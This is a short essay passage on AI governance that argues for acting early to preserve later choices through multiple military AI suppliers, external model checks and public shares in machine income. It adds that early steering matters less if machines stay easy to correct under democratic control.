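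It makes sense, then, to act early to keep later choices open, for example by having several suppliers of military AI, outside checks on models and a public share in the income from machines. Detailed decisions about what machines should value can wait if those protections hold.

Early steering would matter less if competition soon undid whatever people decided now, or if machines remained easy to correct, so that later generations could repair today's mistakes. If machines had done nearly all the work in a country for a generation, and voters could still remove the government and change what the machines did, that would be strong evidence that people don't need to settle these questions beforehand.
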